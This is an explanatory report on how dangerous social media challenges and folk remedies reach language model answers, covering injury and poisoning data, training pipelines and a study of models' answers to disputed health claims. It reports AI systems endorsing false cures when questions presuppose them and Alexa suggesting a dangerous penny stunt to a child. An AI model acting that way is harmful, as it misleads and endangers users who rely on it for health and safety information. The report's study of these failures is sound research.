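# How dangerous online folk remedies and challenges reach the answers of AI models

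## Dangerous challenges, folk remedies and the sources of a model's answers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text, most of it copied from the public web. That text includes many pages about stunts that injure the teenagers who film and copy them, and about home cures that poison or burn the people who use them. Some pages promote these practices, while others mock them or warn against them. People now ask language models about their health and about things their children have seen online. How much of the dangerous material reaches the models' answers, and how it gets there, is still disputed.

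### Two kinds of dangerous practice

A social media challenge is an activity that people film themselves doing and then post so that others will copy it. *Understanding youth participation in social media challenges* (Kobilke and Markiewitz, 2024) reviewed 66 studies and found that the definitions did not agree. Its own definition is based on user-made content, an invitation to repeat the act, and fast spread aided by hashtags, captions or sound clips. A *dangerous challenge* is a risky stunt of this kind. In the cinnamon challenge, people can inhale the dry spice, which does not dissolve in the lungs and can inflame them or set off a fatal asthma attack, according to *Factors Contributing to Adolescents’ and Young Adults’ Participation in Web-Based Challenges* (Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues, 2021). In the Tide Pod challenge, people ate capsules of toxic laundry detergent. In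 the "Superman challenge", which spread in Europe in December 2024, friends throw a participant into the air and sometimes fail to catch them. *High-velocity trauma by social media* (Sennert, Schoof and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting broken forearms seen at one Hamburg hospital.

A challenge can be dangerous even if it serves a good cause. The Ice Bucket Challenge raised money for research into the nerve disease ALS, but Kobilke and Markiewitz class it as high in danger because cold shock can strain the heart.

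A *folk remedy* is a treatment that people pass on outside medicine. This section concerns those that injure the patient or replace effective care. Greta and azarcon are orange powders that some Latin American families give to children for stomach upsets and teething. The Virginia Department of Health's *Lead in Home Remedies and Medicines* (2024) lists both as likely to contain lead, which damages the brain and slows growth. Black salve is a corrosive paste that its sellers promote for skin cancer. It can kill healthy tissue and leave scars while the cancer advances. *A case of compound X (black salve) self-treated melanoma in situ*, a 2025 case report, notes that American and Australian regulators have warned against it.

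People take up dangerous challenges and folk remedies for different reasons. Someone who takes up a challenge is performing for an audience, often a young one, and Nationwide Children's Hospital (2026) points to the pull of likes and friends' approval. People use folk remedies to get well or to make a child well, usually in private. A remedy also comes with a claim, "X cures Y", that is true or false and that a web page can support or contradict. A challenge has no such claim, so endorsing one means encouraging people to do it.

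Harm from a remedy can also stay hidden. Most people with raised lead levels have no symptoms, according to *Folk Medicine*, an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A parent who writes on a forum that the powder settled the baby's stomach may therefore be honest, but the post will still mislead readers and any model trained on it.

### Filmed stunts and written cures

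A model trained on text can learn only what someone has written down, and challenges may differ from folk remedies in how much writing they produce. Challenges spread as video. Khasawneh and colleagues report that by 2013 YouTube held more than 51,100 public clips of people attempting the cinnamon challenge, some with over 19 million views. A clip leaves little text beyond a title and some comments. Fuller written accounts of a challenge tend to come later, from reporters, hospitals and schools, most of whom warn people not to try it.

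Folk remedies have promoters who write about them. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2021), sent a letter to a New Mexico company that was taking orders for black salve on its website. In *A Review of Black Salve*, Croaker, King and colleagues (2017) examined four health claims from sales copy, including that the paste spares healthy skin and that it cures as well as conventional treatment does. *Basal Cell Carcinoma Self-Treated With an Escharotic Agent (Black Salve)*, another case report from 2025, describes a 68-year-old man who used the paste to avoid surgery because anecdotes on websites had convinced him that it was natural and a cure.

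A reasonable hypothesis is that dangerous challenges appear in a model's training text mostly in warnings, while folk remedies appear much more often in advertisements and testimonials. If so, models should give safer answers about challenges than about folk remedies.

Some evidence supports the part of the hypothesis about remedies. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched Dolma, an open collection of training data, for documents that back disputed medical claims. These came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and hardly any came from peer-reviewed research or medical encyclopedias. None of the twelve claims they studied concerned a challenge, so there is no comparable count for challenges.

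Some cases don't fit this pattern well. Remedies also do well on video. In 2015 *YouTube Videos Related to Skin Cancer* found that 23 of 83 popular videos posted by consumers were about black salve, with more than three million views in total. During the pandemic, a herbalist's video in Afghanistan led hundreds of people to queue for a supposed COVID-19 cure in which the health ministry found opioids, according to *Event-Based Surveillance of Poisonings and Potentially Hazardous Exposures*. Greta and azarcon, by contrast, can spread offline. Santa Cruz County health officials describe relatives and healers who offer such powders without knowing they contain lead. Advice passed on by word of mouth leaves few sales pages, and much of the English text on these two powders may well come from health departments.

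Some challenges exist almost entirely in writing. The Blue Whale challenge was supposedly a game that led teenagers through a series of tasks to suicide. Newspapers around the world covered it, but *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* found too little evidence that it was ever real. In Hwb's *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges*, Zoe Hilton of the safeguarding agency Praesidio classes such stories as hoaxes. A model could learn the whole plot from articles meant to alert parents, because a warning has to name the challenge and often describes it.

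### From web page to answer

An invented example can show how a claim gets from a web page to a model's answer. Suppose a seller, two bloggers and a forum regular praise tea made from a plant called brindleroot as a cure for kidney infections. The tea actually damages the liver, and people who rely on it put off the antibiotics they need. A poison centre has published one page warning against it.

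The first stage is the crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies web pages in bulk and gives the archive away. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from it to build the model in *Olmo 3*, and published the data and code for every step. Other developers use it too. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) names three widely used open collections that all derive from Common Crawl, so one seller's page can end up in many models. A crawl also misses anything published after it. The older collection C4 predates COVID-19 and contains nothing about it, as Jia and colleagues observe, and if the poison centre posted its notice a week after the crawl, the notice is missing too.

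Developers then clean the crawl to produce a *pretraining corpus*, the text a model learns from. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a typical sequence. Software first extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and boilerplate. Rules then remove repetitive or low-quality pages, a classifier removes content that the developer's policy prohibits, another program deletes near-duplicates, and other models score the remaining text for quality. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the standard rules measure length, repetition and the share of symbols, and newer classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles educational material.

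Nothing in that list checks whether brindleroot works. A fluent article on how the tea "flushes" the kidneys would probably pass every test, unless the developer's policy covered false cures. Jia and colleagues similarly complain that the usual filters catch profanity and hate speech, while methods for catching subtle medical falsehoods remain underdeveloped. Cleaning can also remove corrections. *MobileLLM-R2* keeps only documents of between 50 and 100,000 words, which would exclude a two-line post from someone whose liver failed if it were alone on its page. Boilerplate removal may delete a disclaimer in the footer. Removing duplicates reduces a seller's forty copied product pages to one, but it does the same to a warning that forty newspapers reprinted.

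The remaining text is used for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on a mix of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This measure depends on how well the model predicts the text, regardless of whether the text is true. If "cures" usually follows "brindleroot tea" in the training text, the model learns to assign "cures" a high probability there.

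One way to express the balance of the text is the *support ratio*, the share of documents endorsing a claim among those that take a side on it. For brindleroot, that is four out of five, or 0.8. But with only five such pages among billions, the model may retain nothing about brindleroot and may answer by analogy with what it has learned about other herbal teas.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions until *post-training* teaches it to. Ettinger and colleagues trained their models first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. Post-training took about nine days for their larger model, compared with about 47 for everything before it. Probably nobody wrote an example about brindleroot, but examples that caution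 against other unproven herbs could still teach the model a general habit of caution. The model would then contradict the claim even though four of its five sources supported it. Other training goals can conflict with that habit. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 to be concise, and a short answer could easily omit the sentence about the liver.

Many chatbots add *retrieval*, in which the system fetches web pages when the question arrives and writes its answer from them. The answer then depends on which page the search returns. The poison centre's notice can correct the model even if it was published too late for the crawl, but the seller's page can just as easily undo good post-training. Something similar happened in 2021, when Amazon's voice assistant Alexa found a dangerous penny stunt on the web and suggested it to a child.

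The last source is the user's own wording. A user who asks "Is there any evidence that brindleroot tea cures kidney infections?" can be told no. But "How does brindleroot tea cure kidney infections?" is a *presuppositional question*, meaning that it assumes the tea works and asks only how. A model that strongly tends to go along with its user may answer with a mechanism.

A bad answer about brindleroot could therefore come from the training corpus, a gap in post-training, a retrieved page or the question itself, and the answer alone will rarely show which. Turning retrieval off or asking the same question in two forms can help separate these causes.

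### Four outcomes, and what it means to amplify

"The model talked about a dangerous practice" covers several quite different events. The table gives an invented answer for each.

| Outcome | An answer about brindleroot tea |
|---|---|
| Describes the practice | Some herbalists give this tea for kidney infections. It has no proven benefit and can harm the liver. |
| Recommends it | Try brindleroot tea for a few days before you see a doctor. |
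| Warns against it | Do not drink this. It can damage your liver, and a kidney infection needs prompt medical treatment. |
| Leaves the danger out | Brindleroot tea is a traditional drink for kidney complaints, though studies have not confirmed that it works. |

The last answer contains no false statement, and many graders would pass it. Jia and colleagues, for instance, sorted answers into denial, neutral and supportive, according to whether the model rejected the claim. These categories suit their question about belief, but they cannot separate an answer that calls a remedy useless from one that calls it poisonous. This matters because a reader with a sick child may decide that a useless remedy is still worth trying.

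Even a clear recommendation does not show that a model makes things worse overall. In this field, a model *amplifies* a dangerous practice if more people encounter it or act on it than would have through the sources they would otherwise have used, and *dampens* it if fewer do. Suppose a thousand people ask a model about kidney infections and its answers lead twenty of them to brindleroot. If a search engine would have led sixty to it, the model has dampened the practice. If those people would instead have called a pharmacist, or done nothing and gone to the doctor when the fever rose, the same answers have amplified it. Jia and colleagues had no search engine or social media feed for comparison, so their results are evidence about what models repeat but cannot establish amplification.

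More people can also hear about a practice even as fewer act on it. TikTok's *Online challenges* asks users not to share warnings, on the grounds that each one exposes more people to the challenge or hoax. Internet Matters' *TikTok explores effective responses to dangerous online challenges* cites a 2019 finding that media attention to hoax challenges increased young people's interest in them. A model that brings up a stunt to condemn it likewise exposes any child who had never heard of it.

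There are three competing views of how models handle dangerous challenges and folk remedies from the web. The first is that models learn these practices in training and repeat them roughly to the extent that the training data endorses them. The second is that models avoid endorsing them, because accurate text outweighs the bad and post-training teaches models to warn or refuse. The third is that the problem arises mostly when someone asks a question, because of the pages that retrieval brings in and questions that assume the practice works.

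## What injury and poisoning records show

We can't tell whether a model increases or reduces the harm from a dangerous practice without knowing how many people the practice was already hurting, and nobody has a good count. Hospitals and poison centres record the injury and usually the substance, but only sometimes that the patient was copying a video or treating a fever with something bought online. Cornell and Peden, who study beach safety in Sydney, describe research on injuries and deaths related to social media as limited. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Risky Social Media Challenges* (2026) summarises a review of more than twenty years of studies, which linked many challenges to injury and death but paid very little attention to prevention.

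### Four ways of counting

Poison centres advise callers by telephone and record each case. In the United States they pool these records in a national database, where staff code the reason for each exposure, such as accident, misuse, abuse or suspected suicide. The data arrive fast enough to reveal a fad within days. But "exposures" include cases where no one was poisoned, such as a toddler who licked a detergent packet and felt fine, and staff mostly have to rely on the caller's account. The centres miss anyone whose family or doctor never phones. Publicity also distorts the numbers, because parents who have just seen a warning on the news are more likely to call.

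Emergency-department surveillance covers fewer places but collects more detail. The Canadian Hospitals Injury Reporting and Prevention Program (CHIRPP) takes reports from 11 children's hospitals and 9 general hospitals. The patient or a parent describes how the injury happened in their own words, hospital staff add the diagnosis, and coders read the description for further details. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* reports that the program has collected more than four million records since 1990. According to *The lows of getting high*, the descriptions supply risk factors missing from hospital administrative files and death records, which often rely on less specific codes.

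CHIRPP's hospitals do not serve a defined population, so researchers usually report an injury as a share of all CHIRPP cases. That share can rise just because other injuries have become less common, as may have happened when the pandemic closed playgrounds and sports clubs.

Doctors publish case reports when an injury is new or strange. These reports give the fullest descriptions, but they can't be used to estimate rates because ordinary cases go unpublished. They also show how easily a cause can stay hidden. *A New Spectrum of Self-Injuries* (Laghmiche, Dupire and Franck, 2024) describes a 15-year-old girl with an unexplained round wound on her forearm. Her doctors ran blood tests, took a biopsy and grafted skin over the wound. She eventually admitted that she had hurt herself in a challenge she saw on TikTok. If she hadn't, the hospital would have recorded only a skin lesion of unknown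 cause.

Death records miss few deaths but rarely include a motive. In *Notes from the Field*, Dinwiddie, Tanz and Bitting (2022) studied antihistamines in US overdose deaths that were accidental or of undetermined intent. Their data leave out suicides, and a toxicology result cannot show whether a teenager was copying a video.

Choking games, in which young people cut off their own or each other's air, are even harder to find. Death certificates had no separate code for them, so researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention searched news reports. In 2008 they published a count of 82 probable deaths among Americans aged 6 to 19 between 1995 and 2007. The count misses deaths that no reporter connected with the game, and it may include some suicides. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* is based on interviews with people who had known the dead. Five of the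 adolescents had taken part in challenges, one of which was a choking challenge.

### Detergent packets in Canada and the United States

Records of the early 2018 Tide Pod challenge from two countries seem at first to conflict. Zutrauen, Cheesman and McFaull (2024), in *Pediatric injuries and poisonings associated with detergent packets*, searched CHIRPP for injuries from all types of detergent packet between April 2011 and October 2023. They combined product codes with a search for words such as "tide" and "pod" in English and French, then read each description by hand. After excluding 41 unclear cases and 22 adults, they had 904 cases among people aged 17 or under.

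Children aged four or younger made up 86.5% of these cases, and 97.6% of the cases were unintentional. The typical patient was a toddler who found a packet while playing and bit or squeezed it. Hospitals admitted 65 of the children. CHIRPP contained no deaths from packets, although it captures few deaths of any kind. The 22 intentional cases all involved 10- to 17-year-olds who meant to harm themselves. None of the 904 descriptions mentioned the viral trend.

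This does not show that Canadian teenagers ignored the challenge, because only 47 of the patients were aged 10 to 17. Even if every patient had explained what happened, finding no challenge cases among 47 would be statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. But 413 of the 904 records gave no context for the injury, and a teenager with a parent in the room has good reason not to mention filming a challenge. Zutrauen and colleagues also defined an intentional injury as deliberate harm to oneself or someone else, so a boy who bit a packet to make his friends laugh could have been counted among the accidents.

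Reported exposures in the United States rose sharply in January 2018. *The Role of Primary Care Physicians in Curtailing Harmful Social Media Trends* (Gupta and Dhingra, 2018) reports 39 intentional exposures among adolescents and older people in 2016 and 53 in 2017. In the first 15 days of 2018, poison centres recorded 39 cases among 13- to 19-year-olds, 91% of them deliberate ingestions. The total had reached 86 by the end of the third week, according to Vogt (2018), in *AAPCC*. That is 47 more cases in roughly a week, compared with about one a week in 2017.

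Some of these cases were probably self-harm, since the "intentional" category includes it and every intentional case in the Canadian data was self-harm. But ordinary self-harm is unlikely to multiply so quickly, and videos of people eating packets were spreading at the time. Vogt calls the challenge the likely cause. The centres had already issued a public alert before the later rise, so it is hard to say how much of that rise came from more teenagers eating packets and how much from more people reporting it. Years later, America's Poison Centers, the centres' national association, still mentioned the trend on its page about packets but gave data on the intentional cases only on request.

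The two countries' records can be reconciled. Canada has about a ninth of the population of the United States, so if its teenagers had behaved like American ones, the whole country would have had around ten cases in those three weeks. Some would have been handled by phone, and others would have gone to hospitals outside CHIRPP. The Canadian study could easily miss a short fad among a few teenagers, although it is good evidence about who gets hurt by detergent packets over twelve years. The poison-centre counts are good evidence that something changed in January 2018, but they do not show how many of the teenagers had seen a video.

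In both countries, most of the injuries are among young children. US centres took 12,299 calls about laundry packets in 2017, and HCA Midwest Health (2018) reports that 10,583 of them, or 86%, concerned children aged five and under. The centres averaged about 700 packet calls every three weeks that year, so the 86 teenage cases in the three weeks at the height of the fad equalled about an eighth of the usual number.

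Newsday pointed out during the scare that laundry-packet poisonings were falling overall. The fad had little visible effect on the yearly figures. Fortune (2019) quotes Kate Reynolds, who led a study of the 2018 data, as finding them remarkably similar to the 2017 data. Safer packaging probably affected the number of poisonings more than any video did. The CPSC, the US product-safety regulator, reports in *Liquid Laundry Packets Post Implementation Period Report Through 2018* that nearly all packets on sale met a voluntary safety standard by December 2016. In CHIRPP, packet poisonings rose until 2015 and then fell by about 15% a year, while eye injuries kept rising.

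### Diphenhydramine and other challenges

Diphenhydramine, an allergy and sleep medicine sold under brands such as Benadryl, can cause seizures and dangerous heart rhythms in overdose. A challenge to take too much of it began spreading in 2020, mostly on TikTok. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Intentional Benadryl Misuse* (2026) reports that calls about intentional use by people under 25 were nearly zero before 2020, then rose steeply at the same time as the challenge. But the pandemic also began that year, and the department's count does not separate teenagers who copied a video from those who took the drug for other reasons.

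The newest national figures are larger and harder to interpret. According to America's Poison Centers' *Increase in Diphenhydramine Abuse Among Teens Reported to U.S. Poison Centers* (2026), cases involving diphenhydramine among 13- to 19-year-olds rose 31.9%, from 10,068 in 2024 to 13,284 in 2025, while teenage cases for all substances rose 5.1%. In the first five months of 2026 there were 6,179 cases in which diphenhydramine was the only substance, more than double the number a year earlier. The 2026 count uses a narrower definition than the annual totals, so the two cannot be compared directly.

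America's Poison Centers attributes the rise mainly to teenagers taking the drug to get high, but its own figures offer only limited support for this. The centres linked 13.2% of the 2026 cases, or about 816, to intentional abuse, up from 7.3% in 2020. If the total more than doubled, it grew by at least 3,090 cases, so abuse can account for no more than about a quarter of the growth.

Suicidal overdoses probably make up a large part of the rest. In the months around the peak of Google searches for the challenge, US centres recorded 1,609 suicidal ingestions of diphenhydramine by school-aged children and 266 cases of misuse or abuse. Anyone who attributes every teenage diphenhydramine case to the challenge will overstate its effect several times over and may miss a child who needs mental health care.

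Individual deaths can also be hard to link to online challenges. In June 2026 the Connecticut Office of the Child Advocate's *Diphenhydramine and Safe Storage* (2026) confirmed that three children had died of apparent overdoses within two months. Journalists had asked whether a TikTok challenge was responsible, and the office said it could not confirm a connection.

The best figures on the cinnamon challenge are old. Grant-Alfieri, Schaechter and Lipshultz reported in 2013 that US poison centres had taken 51 calls about teenagers and cinnamon in 2011 and 178 in the first half of 2012. Only a minority of the cases needed medical attention. The fad was real, and its usual result was a coughing fit, with a small risk of something far worse.

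There is even less data on skin burns. Besides the girl with the forearm wound, Laghmiche and colleagues describe a nine-year-old whose second-degree cold burn from a deodorant spray left a discoloured scar. Gupta and Dhingra cite 167,000 videos of another skin-freezing challenge, most popular among 12-year-olds, but have no count of the burns. The number of videos is a poor measure of injuries because one injured child may appear in many clips and another in none.

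The most recent hospital series, published by Sennert and colleagues in October 2026, covers injuries from the Superman challenge, in which children are thrown in the air and caught. In December 2024, eight children aged 12 to 14 arrived at one hospital within ten days. Six had fractures, including one who had rebroken a previously injured arm, and two had only bruises. A cluster like this, with a known cause and an unusual pattern of injury, is stronger evidence of a challenge's effect than a rise in phone calls. The series still gives no injury rate, because nobody knows how many children in Hamburg were thrown.

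### Why young people join in

Warnings about these stunts usually explain the danger. Khasawneh and colleagues tested other possible influences on whether people take part, in a survey of 471 people aged 13 to 35. About a third had done the cinnamon challenge, about a third had done the Ice Bucket Challenge, and the rest had never joined a challenge. Participants rated how they felt about the activity, what they expected to gain, what other people thought of it and how capable they felt of doing it.

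The belief that other people approved was the strongest predictor of having taken part in the cinnamon challenge. A one-unit rise in that belief multiplied the odds of participation by 3.15 (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 5.15). The belief that others were doing it multiplied the odds by 1.78, and the expectation of a worthwhile result multiplied them by 1.52. Perceived approval mattered most among people inclined to go along with others. Expected enjoyment did not clearly predict participation in the cinnamon challenge, although positive feelings did predict participation in the Ice Bucket Challenge.

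The survey asked people about something they had already done, and those who have swallowed cinnamon on camera may later overestimate how many people approved. More than four in five participants were female, so the results may not apply to boys. Still, the finding fits what Sennert and colleagues suggest about the girls in their series, that fear of exclusion can override their usual caution. If approval is the main motive, a warning that a stunt is popular could encourage people to try it, even if the warning describes the injuries accurately.

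### Poisonings from folk remedies

The deadliest well-documented case of a false cure in recent years began in early 2020, when messages spread in Iran that drinking alcohol protected against COVID-19. Alcohol is illegal there, and some of what people bought on the black market contained methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill. By late April Iran's health ministry had counted 5,011 people poisoned and 525 dead. The national coroner's authority counted 728 deaths from alcohol poisoning between 20 February and 7 April, compared with 66 in the previous year. A ministry adviser said that about 200 people had died outside hospital, which would explain the difference between the two counts.

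Neither total separates people who drank to ward off the virus from people who drank for pleasure and were poisoned through a supplier's carelessness. The excess over the previous year is a better measure of the rumour's effect, although the epidemic may also have disrupted the usual supply of bootleg alcohol. Even if the rumour caused only a small part of the excess, it killed dozens of people within weeks.

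Ivermectin, a legitimate medicine for parasites, became a folk remedy when people took it for COVID-19 without medical advice. In August 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that poison-centre calls about the drug had risen in July to five times their pre-pandemic level. Prescription counts give a rough measure of how many people were taking it. By mid-August pharmacies were filling more than 88,000 prescriptions a week, about 24 times the earlier average. Calls had grown much more slowly than prescriptions, which suggests that most people who took prescribed tablets did not call a poison centre.

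Prescription data don't include veterinary ivermectin, though. Temple, Hoang and Hendrickson described 21 people whose cases were reported to the Oregon Poison Center in August 2021, after a year in which it had averaged less than one such call a month. Seventeen had bought veterinary versions of the drug. Six were hospitalized with toxic effects, and none died. Most were over 60, much older than the teenagers in the detergent data.

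Chlorine dioxide is an industrial bleach that sellers promote as a cure for autism, malaria and COVID-19. Drinking it can cause severe vomiting, dangerous dehydration and liver failure. NBC News reported in 2019 that US poison centres had handled more than 16,000 cases involving the chemical in five years, including eight deaths. The total covers contact for any reason, including ordinary use as a disinfectant, so the number of recorded cases in which people drank it as medicine could be far lower. Other such cases may never have been reported, particularly when parents had given it to a child.

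More recent evidence is scattered. During the 2025 measles outbreak in Texas, a hospital in Lubbock found abnormal liver function in several children who had taken too much vitamin A, which some families were using against the disease. The reports of black salve injuries published that year each describe a single case. No national count for 2025 or 2026 is comparable to the one for diphenhydramine, but that is not good evidence that folk remedies have become safer.

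Poisoning records also leave out people whose remedy was harmless in itself but replaced effective treatment. When a cancer patient dies this way, the death is recorded as a death from cancer. A 2018 study by Johnson, Park, Gross and Yu compared 281 US cancer patients who chose alternative medicine alone with similar patients who had conventional treatment. The first group died at about 2.5 times the rate of the second.

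### Comparing the burden, and whether fame tracks injury

Folk remedies have caused far more recorded deaths than dangerous challenges. American researchers could link 82 deaths to choking games over thirteen years, while the Iranian poisonings killed several times that many people in about two months. The comparison is rough because the poisonings were a national emergency that mostly affected adults, whereas the choking games killed children over a long period, and each child lost many more years of life. The gap could also be smaller if videos prompted even a modest share of the teenage diphenhydramine overdoses.

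The count of challenge injuries probably errs in both directions, because some people are too ashamed to report how they were hurt, while publicity leads to unrelated cases being counted. Most of the likely errors in the folk remedy count make it too low, because lead builds up without symptoms and poison centres don't record the harm done when people use a remedy instead of getting medical care. Chlorine dioxide is an exception. Overall, remedies very likely do more harm than challenges, but nobody can yet say how much more.

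Injuries from some challenges do rise and fall with the challenge's fame. US poison-centre reports of children swallowing diphenhydramine, laundry packets, nutmeg and cinnamon increased around the months when searches for the corresponding challenge peaked. Suicidal ingestions mostly peaked a month or two after misuse did. This timing doesn't establish that fame caused the injuries, because people also search Google after news of an injury.

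When comparing practices, popularity is a poor guide to danger. Schneider, Reedy and colleagues (2025), in *A content analysis of the Orbeez Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok*, collected 125 videos about toy guns that fire water beads. The videos had more than 255 million views in total, while two earlier studies had together found 36 serious eye injuries from such beads over several years. Schneider and colleagues describe one teenager who lost his sight at once and regained it only after surgery. Only five of the 125 videos mentioned injury, and only 27 showed anyone shooting at a person, so the views reflected interest in the toy as much as participation in the challenge.

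Gupta and Dhingra discuss another famous challenge that, like Blue Whale, had little evidence behind it. In 2018, news outlets presented a stunt with condoms as a teenage epidemic, but most of the YouTube videos about it discouraged people from trying it, and reporters could confirm very few attempts.

American poison centres recorded more than 114,000 exposures to laundry packets among children under six between 2014 and 2022, according to figures that Zutrauen and colleagues cite. Among older adults, some of whom have dementia, packet exposures rose more than 400% between 2012 and 2020. Few of these people were taking part in a challenge, and their accidents attracted much less attention than the teenagers who were. Since web text tends to follow publicity, a language model has probably been trained on far more text about the Tide Pod challenge than about the toddlers and older people who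 face most of the danger from the same product.

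## The case that web training makes models carry dangerous practices

The first of the three competing views is that dangerous practices get into a model's answers mainly because the model absorbs what its training text recommends. Thousands of web pages endorse useless or harmful treatments. If a model learns from them as it learns from everything else, it should be more likely to repeat a false claim when more of its training text endorses it. The problem may be getting worse because reputable publishers are now blocking AI crawlers and people are using AI to produce remedy books and videos in bulk.

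The best evidence for this view is the May 2025 study by Jia and colleagues. They measured how three public corpora treated twelve disputed or debunked health claims, then asked models about the same claims.

### Counting endorsements

Most companies keep their pretraining corpora secret, so Jia and colleagues used three open ones, Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and C4 (0.15 trillion). They paired each corpus with a model. OLMo Instruct 7B was trained on Dolma and Flan T5 11B on C4 (7B and 11B mean 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts). Alpaca 7B is a looser match for RedPajama because it is built on LLaMA, and RedPajama is a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data.

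For each claim, the researchers chose two keywords, such as "fluoride" and "cancer", and used a search tool to find every document containing both. Because many pages mention both words in unrelated places, they looked for documents with the keywords within 200 characters of each other, and kept at most 100 per claim. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither.

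Let *S*, *A* and *U* be the numbers of documents with each label. The support ratio is then:

support ratio = *S* / (*S* + *A*)

A second formula scales the sample up to the whole corpus. If *N* documents contain both keywords, and *C* of the *D* documents scanned have them close together, then:

estimated supporting documents = *S* / (*S* + *A* + *U*) × *C* / *D* × *N*

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200,000 documents contain both keywords, and the researchers scan 400 of them to find 100 with the keywords close together. Of those 100, GPT-4o labels 30 as supporting, 50 as opposing and 20 as neither. The support ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 200,000 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 15,000.

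The table gives the results for Dolma. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Claim | Support ratio | Supporting documents | Opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 |
| Fluoridated water raises cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 2,400 |
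| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 |
| Masks lower blood oxygen | 29% | 390 | 950 |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 3,300 |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 3,100 |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 |
| MMS treats autism | 6% | 120 | 1,900 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 |

Gerson therapy is a dietary regime that promoters offer as a cancer cure. Chelation is a treatment for lead poisoning that uses metal-binding drugs. MMS is the sellers' name for a chlorine dioxide bleach.

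The claim that vaccines cause autism has about nine times as many supporting documents as the claim about fluoride and cancer. But it also has about thirty times as many opposing documents, because doctors, reporters and health agencies have spent years rebutting it. Far fewer people have rebutted the fluoride claim, and none of the three models' answers denied it. None denied the claim about magnets and arthritis either, although Dolma contains only about 330 documents that support it. The fluoride and magnet claims also had high ratios in the other corpora: 75% and 95% in C4, and 56% and 54% in RedPajama.

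Some documents in the Dolma corpus dispute even well-established medical facts. Among documents that took a side on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective, 17% opposed the claim, and Jia and colleagues traced this to personal anecdotes.

### Why refutations matter

The ratio might predict answers better than the count because of how models train. If a share *r* of the pages discussing a claim endorse it, and the model gives an endorsement the probability *p*, its average prediction error is −*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *r*. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion found in the text, whether there are a thousand pages or a million. This account is simplified, since real pages differ in wording and context.

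The number of pages should still affect whether the model learns about the claim at all. In a separate test of medical abbreviations, Jia and colleagues found that models more often gave the right meaning when the abbreviation appeared more often in training text, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Larger models also learned rarer abbreviations. If the same is true of remedies, a large model could learn an obscure one from a handful of pages that a small model would forget.

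To test the idea on the disputed claims, the researchers scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for support. They asked about each claim in two ways and added the scores, so a claim could score up to 4. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings agree.)

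The researchers also split the claims into halves by support ratio. Alpaca averaged 1.5 on the half with higher ratios and 0.5 on the other. When they split the claims by number of supporting documents instead, the pattern reversed, and Alpaca averaged 0.67 on the half with more documents and 1.33 on the other. OLMo averaged 0.67 and 0.33 when split by ratio, and 0.5 on both halves when split by count.

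These results favour the ratio only weakly. With twelve claims, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and Jia and colleagues do not call either correlation strong. OLMo's difference of 0.33 amounts to two points across six claims, the same change that would result from replacing one denial with a supportive answer.

If the ratio does drive the answers, refutations are valuable training text. Adding about 8,000 refutations to Dolma, without removing anything, would lower the fluoride claim's ratio from 61% to 31%, the level of the vaccine claim. The most worrying remedies would then be those that have a few enthusiastic sellers and are too obscure for anyone to refute. Deleting every page that mentions a remedy could also backfire, because it would remove the refutations.

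### Two ways of asking

Jia and colleagues put each claim to four general models, adding LLaMA 3.1 Instruct 8B, whose corpus is not public. When asked directly whether there was any evidence for the claim, the models denied it in 85% of answers, supported it in 10% and stayed neutral in 4%. With questions that assumed the claim was true, denials fell to 54%, support rose to 31%, and 13% of answers were neutral. If each model answered each question once, supportive answers rose from about 5 to about 15 out of 48.

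All four models correctly answered that no reliable data showed that chelation treats cancer when they were asked directly whether any evidence did. When asked how chelation treats cancer, Flan T5 answered outright that people use it for that purpose. The answers from Alpaca and LLaMA hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence.

Extra medical training did not solve the problem. Models adapted with biomedical papers, clinical notes or guidelines supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed the claims were true. Several of these models started from different base models, so only a rough comparison with the general models is possible.

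The twelve support ratios in Dolma average about 32%. If models repeated the balance of their training text, they should have supported the claims about that often however the question was worded. They did so only for the presuppositional questions. The corpus could still explain the difference if the two kinds of question draw on different parts of it. "Is there any evidence that X treats Y?" sounds like the title of a fact-check, while "How does X treat Y?" sounds like the heading on a sales page. This explanation is plausible, but Jia and colleagues did not test it.

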